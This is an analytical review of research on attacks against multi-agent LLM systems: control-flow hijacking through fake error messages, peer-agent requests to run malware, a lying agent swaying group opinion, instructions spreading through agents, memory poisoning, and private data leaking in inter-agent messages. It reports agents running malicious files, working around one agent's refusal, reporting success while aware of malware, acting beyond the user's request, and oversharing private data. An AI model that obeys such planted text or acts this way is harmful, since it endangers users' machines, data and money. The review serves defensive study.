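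Here $A_1^{\alpha}$ is action $\alpha$ by agent 1, and $A_n^{\sigma(d')}$ is agent $n$ reading the hostile document $d'$. Each arrow passes the output of one action to the agent that acts next. The run is ordinary until agent $n$ reads $d'$, after which the run follows the attacker's plan.

Multi-agent systems are useful partly because they try another approach when one agent gets stuck, and the attack exploits this. An orchestrator that stopped at the first error would fail at many legitimate tasks, since files sometimes need a converter or a different program.

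### Success rates by framework and model

Triedman and colleagues ran their experiments on three frameworks: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In AutoGen they tried three orchestrators: Magentic-One, which keeps a ledger of the task's progress; Selector, which picks the next agent without a ledger; and Round-Robin, which calls the agents in a fixed order. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which newer models have long since replaced.

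In the main test, a web page led the system to download a file and then run it. The researchers used three versions of the false error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60 runs for each model and orchestrator. They changed the code-running agent to stop and log the attempt when it was about to run the attacker's program.

They also ran two comparisons in the same multi-agent systems. In one, the planted text came from three older templates for indirect prompt injection. In the other, the user openly asked the system to do the harmful thing.

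| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injection templates | Open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | – | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 50% |

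The paper's main result is that the attack succeeded 45 to 64 per cent of the time, averaged over models. For four of the five orchestrators, the reported average is lower than a plain average of the models' rates, so the rates for individual models are safer to use.

The contrast is clearest with GPT-4o. When the user openly asked for the malicious code, it refused 72 per cent of the time and never ran the code. Under the hijacking attack, it ran the attacker's program in 58 to 90 per cent of runs. This is probably because the model refuses when it recognises a request as harmful, and a request to run a file so that the user can see its contents looks harmless. The Gemini models seldom recognised even the open request as harmful, and they account for 61 of the 67 cases in which that request worked.

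The attack's success rate varied greatly with the form of the bait. When the bait was a file already on the user's machine, the attack succeeded 67 to 77 per cent of the time on AutoGen, 58 per cent on Crew AI and only 3 per cent on MetaGPT. On AutoGen, a web page that held both the false error and the program succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. A screenshot of the redirecting page succeeded 27 to 36 per cent of the time, and a filter that scans only text would not catch it.

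Developers often run multi-agent systems inside a container, which keeps an attacker away from the rest of the machine. But the container still holds any passwords, emails or files the agents need for their work. Triedman and colleagues tested this risk on Crew AI by planting text that told the system to collect personal details about the user and send them out. With GPT-4o driving every agent, the attack worked in 27 per cent of runs when the text came from a web page, compared with 62 per cent for attacks that took control of the machine. The researchers attributed the lower rate to the larger number of steps involved.

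The attack succeeded more often when the orchestrator was a more capable model. When the bait was a local file on Crew AI, the attacker gained control of the machine in 68 to 70 per cent of runs with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, and in 30 to 48 per cent with GPT-4o mini.

### Refusals that did not stop the system

Several runs ended badly even though one agent had objected. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

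These cases are the paper's best signs that dividing the work between agents itself did harm, because the warning existed but was lost in the handoff. They are anecdotes, though, and the paper doesn't report how often one agent's refusal ended the attack and how often another agent worked around it.

In one run, a user asked an AutoGen system to describe a harmless file in the same directory as several attack files. After finishing, the system explored the directory without any instruction from the attacker's file, found one of the attack files and ran it.

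### New attack or better wording

Triedman and colleagues present control-flow hijacking as a new kind of threat because it worked where indirect prompt injection failed. But it is a form of indirect prompt injection by the definition Siu and colleagues use.

The comparison also sets a text written for these systems against existing public templates. Tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that fixed templates like these understate what an attacker can do. A false error message also imitates a trusted source, which Ye and colleagues found works on single models too. Most of the gap may therefore come from the wording, and little from the second agent.

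The Round-Robin results support the same conclusion. That orchestrator calls its agents in a fixed order, so the false error could not change which agent acted next. The attack still succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of runs, and for three of the four models it succeeded more often than on AutoGen's other orchestrators. Apparently the attack can succeed as long as the code-running agent gets its turn and the false error is somewhere in the history it reads.

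### Why checking each step can fail

An obvious defence is to have a second model check each call between agents before it is made, and block it if it doesn't fit the user's request. The Cornell researchers studied defences of this kind in a follow-up paper with Justin Wagle, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

Yang and colleagues follow one of the follow-up's attacks through the system. Outside content enters, trusted agents relay it, and it reaches an agent that can run code or send email. Every step can look valid on its own because the system is allowed to read the content, the task the orchestrator derives from it looks reasonable, and the last agent receives an order from a sender entitled to give one. Someone would have to trace the request to its origin to see that a stranger made it.

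In the emailed-file example, the user wants to know what the file contains, and according to the report, the only way to find out is to run it. A checker that assesses whether running the file would help the user has to approve the step, because the available evidence indicates that it would help. The false statement is in an earlier message that the checker either doesn't see or can't verify. Telling the checker to be stricter would block the attack, but it would also block many legitimate recoveries from real errors.

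The follow-up's own defence, ControlValve, limits the sequences of agent calls the system may make. If a user asks to see a file, for example, the system could call the file-reading agent and then answer the user. The harness would refuse a call to the code-running agent, however plausible the error message, because that call isn't in the permitted sequence. ControlValve applies the older idea of least privilege to the order of calls, and CaMeL uses a related idea.

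Such a limit protects best when the task is simple. If the user asks the system to download a data set and analyse it, the permitted sequence must include reading from the web and running code, and a hijacked run can follow the same sequence. In the Round-Robin runs, a fixed order did not stop the attack when the code-running agent was part of it. The system therefore also needs rules about what each call may do. For example, the code-running agent might be allowed to run programs that the coding agent wrote for this task, but not files that came from outside.

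This restriction makes the agent somewhat less flexible. If a file did need conversion, the run would stop until the user or a trusted component extended the list. How much this matters depends on how often legitimate tasks require unforeseen steps. A fair test would have to include plenty of such tasks, because tasks that always go to plan wouldn't reveal the drawback of any restriction of this kind.

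Yang and colleagues point out that interrupting one transition gives no protection if the attacker can reach the same result another way. For example, a system that refuses to run a file might still email it to a colleague whose own agent will run it.

### Requests from a peer agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, asked more directly whether a model will do for another agent what it refuses to do for a person. They tested 18 models, with versions dated November 2024 to July 2025. In each test, the attacker wanted an agent with terminal access to unpack and run malware on its own machine.

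| Set-up | Where the agent with the terminal gets the command | Models that ran the program at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | From the user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned retrieval | From hidden text in a document that it retrieves | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Peer request | From another agent, which retrieved the document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

In the second and third set-ups, an innocent user asked an ordinary question about the documents. Whenever the program ran, the user also received a correct answer, so nothing on the screen revealed the attack. In the direct test, five models ran the program even after identifying it as malicious.

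The percentages are shares of models, and they don't give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Lupinacci and colleagues wrote six versions of the malicious prompt and ran each up to three times on every model. They counted a model as vulnerable if any of these runs succeeded:

$$\exists\,(p,r)\ \text{such that}\ S_{m,p,r}=1$$

Here $S_{m,p,r}$ is 1 if model $m$ ran the program in run $r$ of prompt $p$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model runs the program one time in ten. Over 18 independent runs, the chance that it does so at least once is $1-0.9^{18}$, or about 85 per cent, so it would most likely count as vulnerable, the same as a model that ran the program every time.

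Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people, which they call "AI agent privilege escalation". This conclusion depends on three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 resisted the poisoned document, and Llama 4 also resisted the direct request, but all three ran the program when another agent asked. The sample is small enough that if the set-up made no difference and each model was equally likely to switch in either direction, all three would still switch the same way one time in four.

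The results for single prompts were similar. The highest success rate for a single prompt was 77.8 per cent for poisoned retrieval, which matches 14 of the 18 models, and 100 per cent for peer requests.

A bigger difficulty is that the set-ups differed in more than the sender. In the first two, the model with the terminal received the command together with a message meant to persuade it, and some models recognised the combination as an attack. In the peer set-up, the model received only the command. Persuasion can work as a warning sign, so removing it may have made the command look more routine.

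In the peer set-up, the agent with the terminal also had a different job, which was only to carry out what the calling agent sent and return the result. In poisoned retrieval, by contrast, the same model could compare the hidden command with the user's question and see that they were unrelated. Building the agents consistently was therefore not enough to isolate trust between agents as the only relevant factor, although Lupinacci and colleagues say it was. They ran no test in which a human user gave the bare command to an agent with the same narrow job. If the three models had obeyed the human too, trust in peers would not explain the result.

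The finding still matters to anyone building such a system, because many products contain a worker agent that sees only a short order and not the user's request, and all 18 models failed in that position at least once. The percentages come from models from mid-2025 or earlier that had minimal instructions about security. Even if later models resist planted text better, they may still obey other agents, since three of the models tested resisted the hidden text but ran the program when it came through another agent.

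### Success rates with different meanings

The 45 to 64 per cent reported by Triedman and colleagues is a share of runs, while the 100 per cent reported by Lupinacci and colleagues is the share of models that failed at least once in up to 18 runs. Comparing the two figures therefore does not show that peer requests are the more dangerous attack.

Applying the second rule to the first study would change its results considerably. On MetaGPT, the hijacking attack succeeded in 90 per cent of runs with GPT-4o and in 2 per cent, or about one run in 60, with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The rule would count both systems as vulnerable, and the attack would score 100 per cent on every orchestrator. A system on Round-Robin would count as vulnerable even to the older injection templates, which almost never worked.

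Yang and colleagues found this problem across the field when they audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Thirteen calculate their own attack success rate, and these rates cover different events and different populations. Yang and colleagues recommend naming the unit, as in "per-run" or "per-message" success rate, and stating which event counts as success.

A single success rate also doesn't show where an attack stopped. An attack scores zero if the first agent ignores the planted text, but also if it passes through three agents and fails only because the last one lacks a permission. In the second case, one careless setting could allow a breach. Yang and colleagues want researchers to report how far each attack got when it can spread between agents.

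### Whether the second agent matters

Neither experiment shows whether interaction made the agents less safe. Triedman and colleagues ran all their comparisons inside multi-agent systems and never gave the same file to one agent with both tools. Lupinacci and colleagues tested single agents, but they changed the wording and the task as well as the number of agents.

Experiments on groups of agents often lack a single-agent comparison. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, 21 works tested failures that a single agent might share. Only six compared the group with a single agent, which is needed to tell whether the group inherited the weakness or amplified it. The other 15 showed that an attack worked on a group, or worked better on one group than on another, but did not test whether one agent would have done just as badly.

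Some failures have no single-agent version, so experiments on them need other controls. Yang and colleagues highlight a study of attacks that split a harmful instruction across several innocent-looking pieces of text. Its researchers tested the pieces separately and then together, so they could attribute the harm to the combination. Of 36 works on failures of this general type, 12 varied the relation between the agents they studied.

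A single-agent version does exist for hijacking, and four arrangements using the same model, tools, permissions and hostile files would be enough to answer the question.

| Arrangement | How the file's text reaches the step that can run code |
|---|---|
| A. One agent | The agent reads the file and can run it |
| B. One agent with an extra step | The agent writes itself a report on the file before it acts |
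| C. Two agents | One agent reads the file and sends its report to the agent that can run code |
| D. Two agents with a label | As in C, but the harness marks the report as containing text from an outside file |

Comparing A with B would show what an extra round of summarising does, since a summary may strip out signs of an attack or make its wording smoother. Comparing B with C would then isolate the effect of a separate sender:

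$$\Delta = p_C - p_B$$

Here $p_B$ and $p_C$ are the shares of runs in which the attacker's program starts. A value near zero would mean the weakness is inherited, and a positive value would mean it is amplified. The value could also be negative, since the second agent might refuse what the first would have done. Yang and colleagues note that the same architecture may raise or lower the risk under different conditions. Comparing C with D would show whether a record of where the text came from helps.

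A false error message written to fool an orchestrator may work well in C and poorly in A for reasons unrelated to safety. The testers should therefore let an adaptive attacker tune the attack text separately for each arrangement, with the same number of attempts for each, and then measure the success rate on fresh runs.

With 60 runs and a true rate near 50 per cent, chance alone can shift the measured rate by about 13 percentage points in either direction. To tell a rate of 50 per cent from one of 60 per cent at the usual standards of confidence, the testers would need almost 400 runs in each arrangement. They would also need harmless files, including some that must be converted or run, because an arrangement that never runs anything would look perfectly safe.

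Logs of these runs would show the path of an attack but would not prove what caused it. Of the 44 works in the audit, 20 recorded full traces, but Yang and colleagues found that only one of those explicitly stated which events depended on which. A tester can check for a cause by replaying a successful attack with one message changed. If the program still starts after the tester removes the false error from the first agent's report, the attack did not need that error to succeed.

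If B and C fail equally often, merging the agents would not help, and developers would do better to work on the code-running tool and what it is allowed to access. If C fails more often than B and D brings the rate back down, a harness that labels every report with its source is worth building.

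## Spread of false information and instructions through groups of agents

In the hijacking experiments, a false report only had to fool one orchestrator once. When agents discuss a question over several rounds, an agent that accepts a false claim repeats it to the others, and they may repeat it back. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a model of human opinion to work out when one dishonest agent can persuade such a group.

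### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the model in 1990 to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. An opinion is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability an agent gives to a hotel being genuine. In each round, the agent mixes its neighbours' current opinions with its own starting opinion:

$$b_i(t+1) = s\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t) + (1-s)\,b_i(0)$$

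Here $b_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to neighbour $j$. The weights add up to 1. The agent's susceptibility, $s$, ranges from 0, where the agent ignores everyone else, to 1, where it has no attachment to its starting opinion. The full model in the paper also lets an agent hold on to its most recent opinion, but adjusting $s$ accounts for that effect when calculating where the opinions settle.

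Suppose three agents are checking a hotel. An attacker controls one of them, which insists that the hotel is genuine and stays at 1. The other two start at 0, and each weighs the other two agents equally. With $s = 0.8$, both honest agents move to $0.8 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0) = 0.4$ in the first round, then to 0.56 and 0.62. They stop moving when the next opinion equals the current one:

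$$b = s\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

This gives about 0.67 for $s = 0.8$ and 0.33 for $s = 0.5$. In the more susceptible group, both honest agents end up believing the hotel is probably genuine, although they began certain it was fake and nobody found new evidence.

At $s = 1$ they would go all the way to 1. Abedini and colleagues show that the same happens in larger groups. If the honest agents have no attachment to their starting opinions, a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually converts everyone connected to it, however little weight they give it.

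### How well the model fits

The researchers tested the model on groups of four, six or eight agents, each with one attacker, using six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents answered 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on which tool suits a request. Each agent first answered alone. The group then exchanged messages for ten rounds, and in every round each agent gave a probability for each option. The attacker's prompt contained a random wrong answer and instructions to defend that answer and rebut the others.

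The researchers fitted the equation afterwards to the probabilities the agents had stated; the agents never used it themselves. It accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation, depending on the language model and the set of questions. The researchers also fitted it to the opinions up to round 7 and used it to predict the last three rounds, where it accounted for 77 to 97 per cent of the variation. The fit was worst for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest of the six models.

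That is close for such a simple equation. But opinions usually settled within ten rounds, so the last three rounds may be easy to predict. Comparing the predictions with a guess that nothing changes after round 7 would show how much the equation adds.

### When one agent dominates

In the paper's terms, an attacker dominates when its starting opinion accounts for more than half of the group's final average. This depends on the attacker's position as well as on $s$. The table's middle column applies the paper's formulas to a group of six in which every agent weighs its neighbours equally. The last column gives measured results for groups of six, averaged over all the models. An attack counts as a success each time an honest agent starts with the right answer and ends with a wrong one. The results include only questions that all the honest agents get right when no attacker is present.

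| Attacker's position | Susceptibility above which it dominates | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star, where the others hear only the attacker | 0.40 | 65% |
| In a group where everyone hears everyone | 0.77 | 33% |
| Edge of a star, where only the centre hears the attacker | 0.87 | 24% |

In the experiments, the three positions rank in the order that the theory predicts. However, the definition of dominance is easy for attackers to meet in small groups, because the average includes the attacker's own opinion. In the three-agent example with $s = 0.5$, the average is 0.56, so the attacker counts as dominant even though both honest agents still think the hotel is probably fake.

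Adding honest agents generally helped, but least when the attacker was at the centre. In theory, an attacker's share of the final average shrinks towards zero as a group of equally weighted agents grows, unless the attacker is at the centre of a star network, in which case its share approaches $s$.

An orchestrator is the centre of a star-shaped network, and Abedini and colleagues conclude that such systems have a smaller safety margin. This is true if the attacker controls the orchestrator or, as in the hijacking experiments, feeds it false text that it passes on. An attacker who controls only a sub-agent is in a weaker position than either of these.

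### Grading agents by their past answers

Developers can lower $s$ by telling the honest agents to be stubborn, and this reduced the success rate for most models. But stubborn agents also resist good arguments, and a group of them may never agree. Abedini and colleagues therefore propose a defence that reduces the weight of unreliable agents only.

The defence needs a central owner who can ask questions with known answers. In one version, each agent first answers ten such questions alone as a warm-up. The owner squares the agent's accuracy to get a trust score, so an agent that gets 80 per cent right scores 0.64. The owner attaches this score to the agent's messages and tells the other agents to follow the most trusted agents rather than a simple majority. Another version skips the warm-up and updates the scores using a random fifth of the questions during the real work.

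The researchers then tried an adaptive attacker, which answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying afterwards. The table gives success rates averaged over the three positions.

| Model | No defence | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Warm-up and random checks, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
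| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up worked well against an attacker that defended a wrong answer every time, because such an agent is easy to grade. It did more harm than good against the adaptive attacker, which had earned a high score that the honest agents trusted. Adding random checks undid most of this damage, but the attacker still did better against three of the five models than it would have with no defence.

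The adaptive attacker knew when the warm-up took place, which Abedini and colleagues call a worst case. A more patient attacker wouldn't need to know this, because it could answer honestly almost every time and lie only about the one decision it cared about. Abedini and colleagues leave that strategy for later work. The defence also does nothing for an open network without an owner, the setting they set out to protect.

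### Why agreement can be weak evidence

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the group's final opinion is a weighted average of its members' starting opinions, so discussion spreads existing evidence without adding any. Real agents can add evidence by looking up facts during the discussion, but their final agreement may still reflect only one agent's persistence.

Agents that never communicate can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same source. Suppose three reviewers each err in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, all three err in $0.1^3$, or 0.1 per cent, of cases. If they all rely on one source, and an attacker has poisoned it in 10 per cent of cases, all three may err in 10 per cent of cases, a hundred times as often, even though each reviewer's own error rate is the same.

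Even a little shared dependence removes most of the benefit. Let $c$ be the share of cases in which a poisoned source misleads everyone, and $q$ each reviewer's independent error rate in the remaining cases. All three then err together with probability

$$P = c + (1-c)\,q^3$$

If $c$ is 2 per cent and each reviewer still errs in 10 per cent of cases overall, $q$ is about 8.2 per cent and $P$ is about 2.05 per cent, about twenty times the rate for independent reviewers. Adding reviewers barely helps, because $P$ can't fall below $c$.

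Yang and colleagues list a shared model, prompt or search tool as other causes of such dependence, none of which requires the agents to conspire. They also cite a study in which reports that were all true led a group to a false conclusion. Three reviewers might truthfully report that a hotel has a website, a working phone number and a listing on a booking site, even though an attacker set up all three.

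Classical methods for reaching agreement among unreliable computers do not solve the problem of false information spreading through a group of agents. They guarantee a correct result only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so three faulty agents in a group of seven are too many. One poisoned source can mislead all seven, and in an open system an attacker may also be able to add agents until at least a third are faulty.

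A harness can record each reviewer's answer before discussion starts, which at least shows how many agents reached the conclusion on their own. It can also give the reviewers different evidence. For the hotel, one agent could check the company register and another could call a number from an independent directory. Using three different models helps against mistakes that one model tends to make, but it doesn't help if all three read the same fraudulent page.

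### Instructions that spread between agents

Agents can pass on harmful instructions as well as false beliefs. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) ran an early experiment on this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles, including a manager and an operator of the laboratory's robot. After the agents had processed two ordinary messages, the researchers sent one of the other five agents an instruction designed to make the robot wreck the laboratory. To succeed, the instruction had to spread through the group to an agent that could run the robot.

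The agents usually rewrote the instruction as they passed it on, so a filter that looked for the original text would have missed many of the later versions.

The researchers tried four defences. Two added safety instructions to every agent's prompt. The passive version told the agent to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told it to work against their spread. The other two were "vaccines", false memories in which the agent had already received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the passive vaccine the agent only refused the request, while in the active one it also warned the other agents. The remembered requests were unrelated to the attack in the test. One asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to a certain address.

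The researchers tested each defence against 12 malicious messages, three times each, on five OpenAI models from 2024. In a separate test, they gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and measured how often the agents complied.

| Defence | Runs in which the laboratory survived | Harmless unusual instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
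| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The "security tax" in the title is the loss of cooperation, which only the safety instructions caused on average. The loss was largest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That model's laboratory survived every run with either set of instructions, so a test of security alone would have shown a perfect result. But the share of harmless requests the model followed fell from 91.7 per cent to 26.1 per cent with the passive instructions and 16.7 per cent with the active ones.

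In the opinion model's terms, the safety instructions lowered the agents' susceptibility to everyone, including honest colleagues who made odd requests. The vaccines may have worked better because they gave the agent a concrete example of what to refuse. The averages combine very different results from individual models. GPT-4o mini lost the laboratory in half of the runs with or without the passive vaccine, and the safety instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less secure.

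The models are old. The attacks were simple, and nobody adapted them to get past the vaccines. Whether agents follow a strange instruction is also only a rough measure of cooperation, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge. A better test would measure how much of its real work the laboratory completed under each defence.

Harmful behaviour can also spread when nobody has planted an instruction. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated harmfully without an outside attacker.

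### Poisoned memory

The vaccines worked because an agent acts on memories that it can't verify, which attackers can also exploit. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false information or an instruction into an agent's stored memory, and the agent retrieves it in later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, includes cases where one poisoned tool result enters memory and affects later sessions without further action by the attacker. If several agents share the memory, the attacker has to reach only one of them.

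Attacking an agent's memory may be easier than some early demonstrations suggested. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that many assumed the attacker had direct access to the memory or the user's account. Another attack used malicious web pages but needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which a memory system that removes duplicates would prevent.

*MemPoison* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of harmful record. Checking each record before saving it can often stop those that are harmful by themselves, but it tends to miss the other two kinds. Some records look plausible individually and do harm only when the agent retrieves them together. For example, an agent might save one note that a hotel has changed banks and another that payments to new accounts need no confirmation. Other records have no effect until an ordinary event triggers them, such as the next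 booking in a certain city.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. An agent could save less and retrieve less often, but it would then forget things its user wants it to remember. The paper adds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

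### Why stopping the spread is not enough

In the three-agent example, memory can preserve the attacker's influence after the attacker has gone. Suppose the owner removes the attacker's agent once the other two have reached 0.67. With $s = 0.8$ and only each other to listen to, they drift back towards their starting opinion of 0, reaching about 0.07 after ten rounds. If both agents instead save 0.67 as their assessment of the hotel and treat it as their starting opinion in the next session, they stay at 0.67 indefinitely.

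Yang and colleagues write that "containment is not recovery". Containment stops harmful influence from reaching anything new, while recovery means finding everything it has already changed, repairing it and checking that the repair worked. For example, a false payment notice from a hotel's page might end up in shared memory. A second agent might then copy the account number into a list of approved payees, and a third might schedule a transfer from that list. Blocking the page stops agents from picking up the notice there again, and deleting the note from shared memory removes the first copy, but the account number is still on the payee list and the transfer is still scheduled.

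*MemoryDojo* measures this difference by separating original poisoned entries from copies that the agent derived from them. For each later session, let $o$ be 1 if the agent retrieves an original and $d$ be 1 if it retrieves a derived copy. The session is exposed if either is 1:

$$u = \max(o, d)$$

Deleting the originals sets $o$ to 0 but doesn't change $d$. Links between records can also expose an agent to poisoned content. In one memory system the benchmark covers, when a search returns a harmless-looking fact linked to the poisoned episode, the agent receives both.

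*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) notes that after a database is restored to an earlier state, a running agent may still have the false claim in its context, along with conclusions it drew from the claim. The paper proposes rolling back the agent's beliefs together with the database. In the hotel example, the harness would have to restart the third agent, or remove the false account number and everything the agent inferred from it, before letting the agent schedule another payment.

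*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 provided any way to roll back to an earlier state. None of the works it examined reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required, and none provided rollback across several agents.

The description of *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agent memory, includes one of the first such measurements. The test put 30 poisoned entries into a memory store, ran a recovery procedure, and scored the result:

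$$RC = \mathrm{HM}(ER, UR) \times RR$$

$ER$ is the share of the poison that the procedure removed, $UR$ is how much useful memory survived, and $RR$ measures whether the poison stayed out afterwards. HM is the harmonic mean, which is zero if either input is zero. A procedure that does nothing therefore scores zero, as does one that wipes the whole store.

Deleting every entry that came from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures. It eliminated four of the five types of poison in the test, all except the "entangled" entries. A detector for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because it searched for injected commands and leaked passwords, while the poison consisted of plausible false facts. The test's developers also proposed the format, and the test favours one of the format's features, so an independent test would be more convincing. But the detector's failure is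 easy to believe, since nothing about a false account number looks suspicious.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, describe a method that does not rely on a record of sources. It disturbs the agent's memories slightly and suppresses any that react abnormally. They report that it cut the success of backdoor attacks, in which a trigger activates the poison, by over 95 per cent. However, a plausible false fact might not react abnormally, and an attacker who knew the method could try to write memories that react normally.

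Deleting by source works only if every record, including summaries written by other agents, lists its source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing who wrote each memory, when, from what source and on what evidence. When someone deletes a memory, it recommends also storing which later claims and actions depended on it. With such records, the owner in the hotel example could trace the false account number from the note to the payee list and cancel the transfer.

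Some repairs are complicated even with the records. If an agent wrote a summary from twenty notes and one of them was false, deleting the summary also removes the information from the other nineteen, so the harness has to regenerate the summary without the false note. Investigators may also need the original text to work out what happened. One solution is to move it to an archive that only people can read. None of this recovers money that has already left the account, so payments still have to be checked before they are made.

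## Private data passed between agents

Agents can also leak private data without being attacked. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a case from their audit of real healthcare systems. A scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation with no private medical data, but it sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent, which needed only enough information to verify the appointment details. In EchoLeak, by contrast, an outsider's email caused the leak.

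### Privacy as a proper flow of information

An agent has to share some private facts to be useful, so a list of secrets is a poor guide to what it may say. Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) proposed instead that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. The developed theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms of the transfer, such as confidentiality or consent.

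Suppose an agent manages a user's medical appointments and work email, and the user is allergic to penicillin and nuts. The agent may tell a clinic about the penicillin allergy before treatment. Sharing the same fact in an email to his employer would be improper because the recipient and the terms of sharing are different. The clinic received the fact for treatment, so its own agent may not pass it to an advertiser. But if the user asks his agent to arrange his meal at a work event, the agent may tell his employer that he can't eat nuts.

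It is harder to tell who receives data when it passes between agents. A clinic's billing agent, for example, may run on the clinic's own machines or belong to another company. Under the stricter rule of data minimisation, each agent receives only the personal data its task requires, whoever runs it. European, US and Quebec privacy laws contain versions of this rule, and AgentLeak tests whether agents follow it.

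### Leaks that the final answer does not show

AgentLeak contains 1,000 tasks, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task comes with a "vault" of sensitive fields, typically 29, but requires only about three of them. To schedule a follow-up appointment, for example, an agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. Experts in each domain decided which data a task required.

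El Yagoubi and colleagues ran the tasks on five models that newer ones have since replaced: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model did each task once as a single agent and once as two agents, with a coordinator delegating to a worker. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

The benchmark covers seven channels: final answers, messages between agents, shared memory, tool inputs, tool results, system logs and saved files. A channel counts as leaking if it contains at least one field the task didn't need, even if the field is paraphrased. The main experiment measured the three channels in this table.

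| Where unneeded data appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| At least one of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

In 41.7 per cent of the two-agent runs, private data leaked inside the system but did not appear in the final answer. This is a share of all runs, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of violations. Data leaked somewhere in 68.9 per cent of the runs, so checking only final answers would have missed $41.7/68.9$, or about 61 per cent, of the runs with leaks.

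A coordinator has to give a worker enough information to continue the job, whereas the person reading the final answer needs only the result. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents tend to hand over the whole context when they delegate, and none of the four frameworks they examined filtered these messages by default. With GPT-4o, private data leaked in 17.2 per cent of final answers and in the messages between agents in 76.8 per cent of runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked the least, at 3.3 and 28.1 per cent.

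Attacks made little difference, as messages leaked in 69.3 per cent of ordinary runs and 66.3 per cent of those with the strongest attacks. Elsewhere the paper attributes its high overall rate to attacks, because a smaller sample without them gave rates of 28 to 35 per cent. This breakdown contradicts that explanation, and the difference between the samples remains unexplained. The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the finding that messages leaked more often than answers did, which held for every model and every field of work.

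It is debatable how many of these leaks violated anyone's privacy. If the coordinator and the worker serve the same hospital under the same duty of confidentiality, it may still be proper for one to send the other a diagnosis the task doesn't require. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that they measure breaches of data minimisation, and that confidentiality is breached only when the data reaches someone unauthorised. Unneeded copies make such a breach more likely, because an attacker may compromise the worker or read the logs.

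The leak rate rises from 43.2 per cent with a single agent to 68.9 per cent with two because the second figure also counts leaks in places that exist only in the two-agent system, such as messages between the agents. In the final answer, which both systems produce, the two-agent system leaked less. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because the coordinator's instructions were more structured.

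A smaller test gives clearer evidence that agents share data improperly. On 100 tasks per model, agents sent sensitive data to outside tools in 62 to 86 per cent of cases, while their final answers leaked almost nothing. Outside tools often belong to other companies, which then receive the data. Sensitive data appeared in the logs even more often than in the tool inputs, because models wrote down private details while reasoning about the task.

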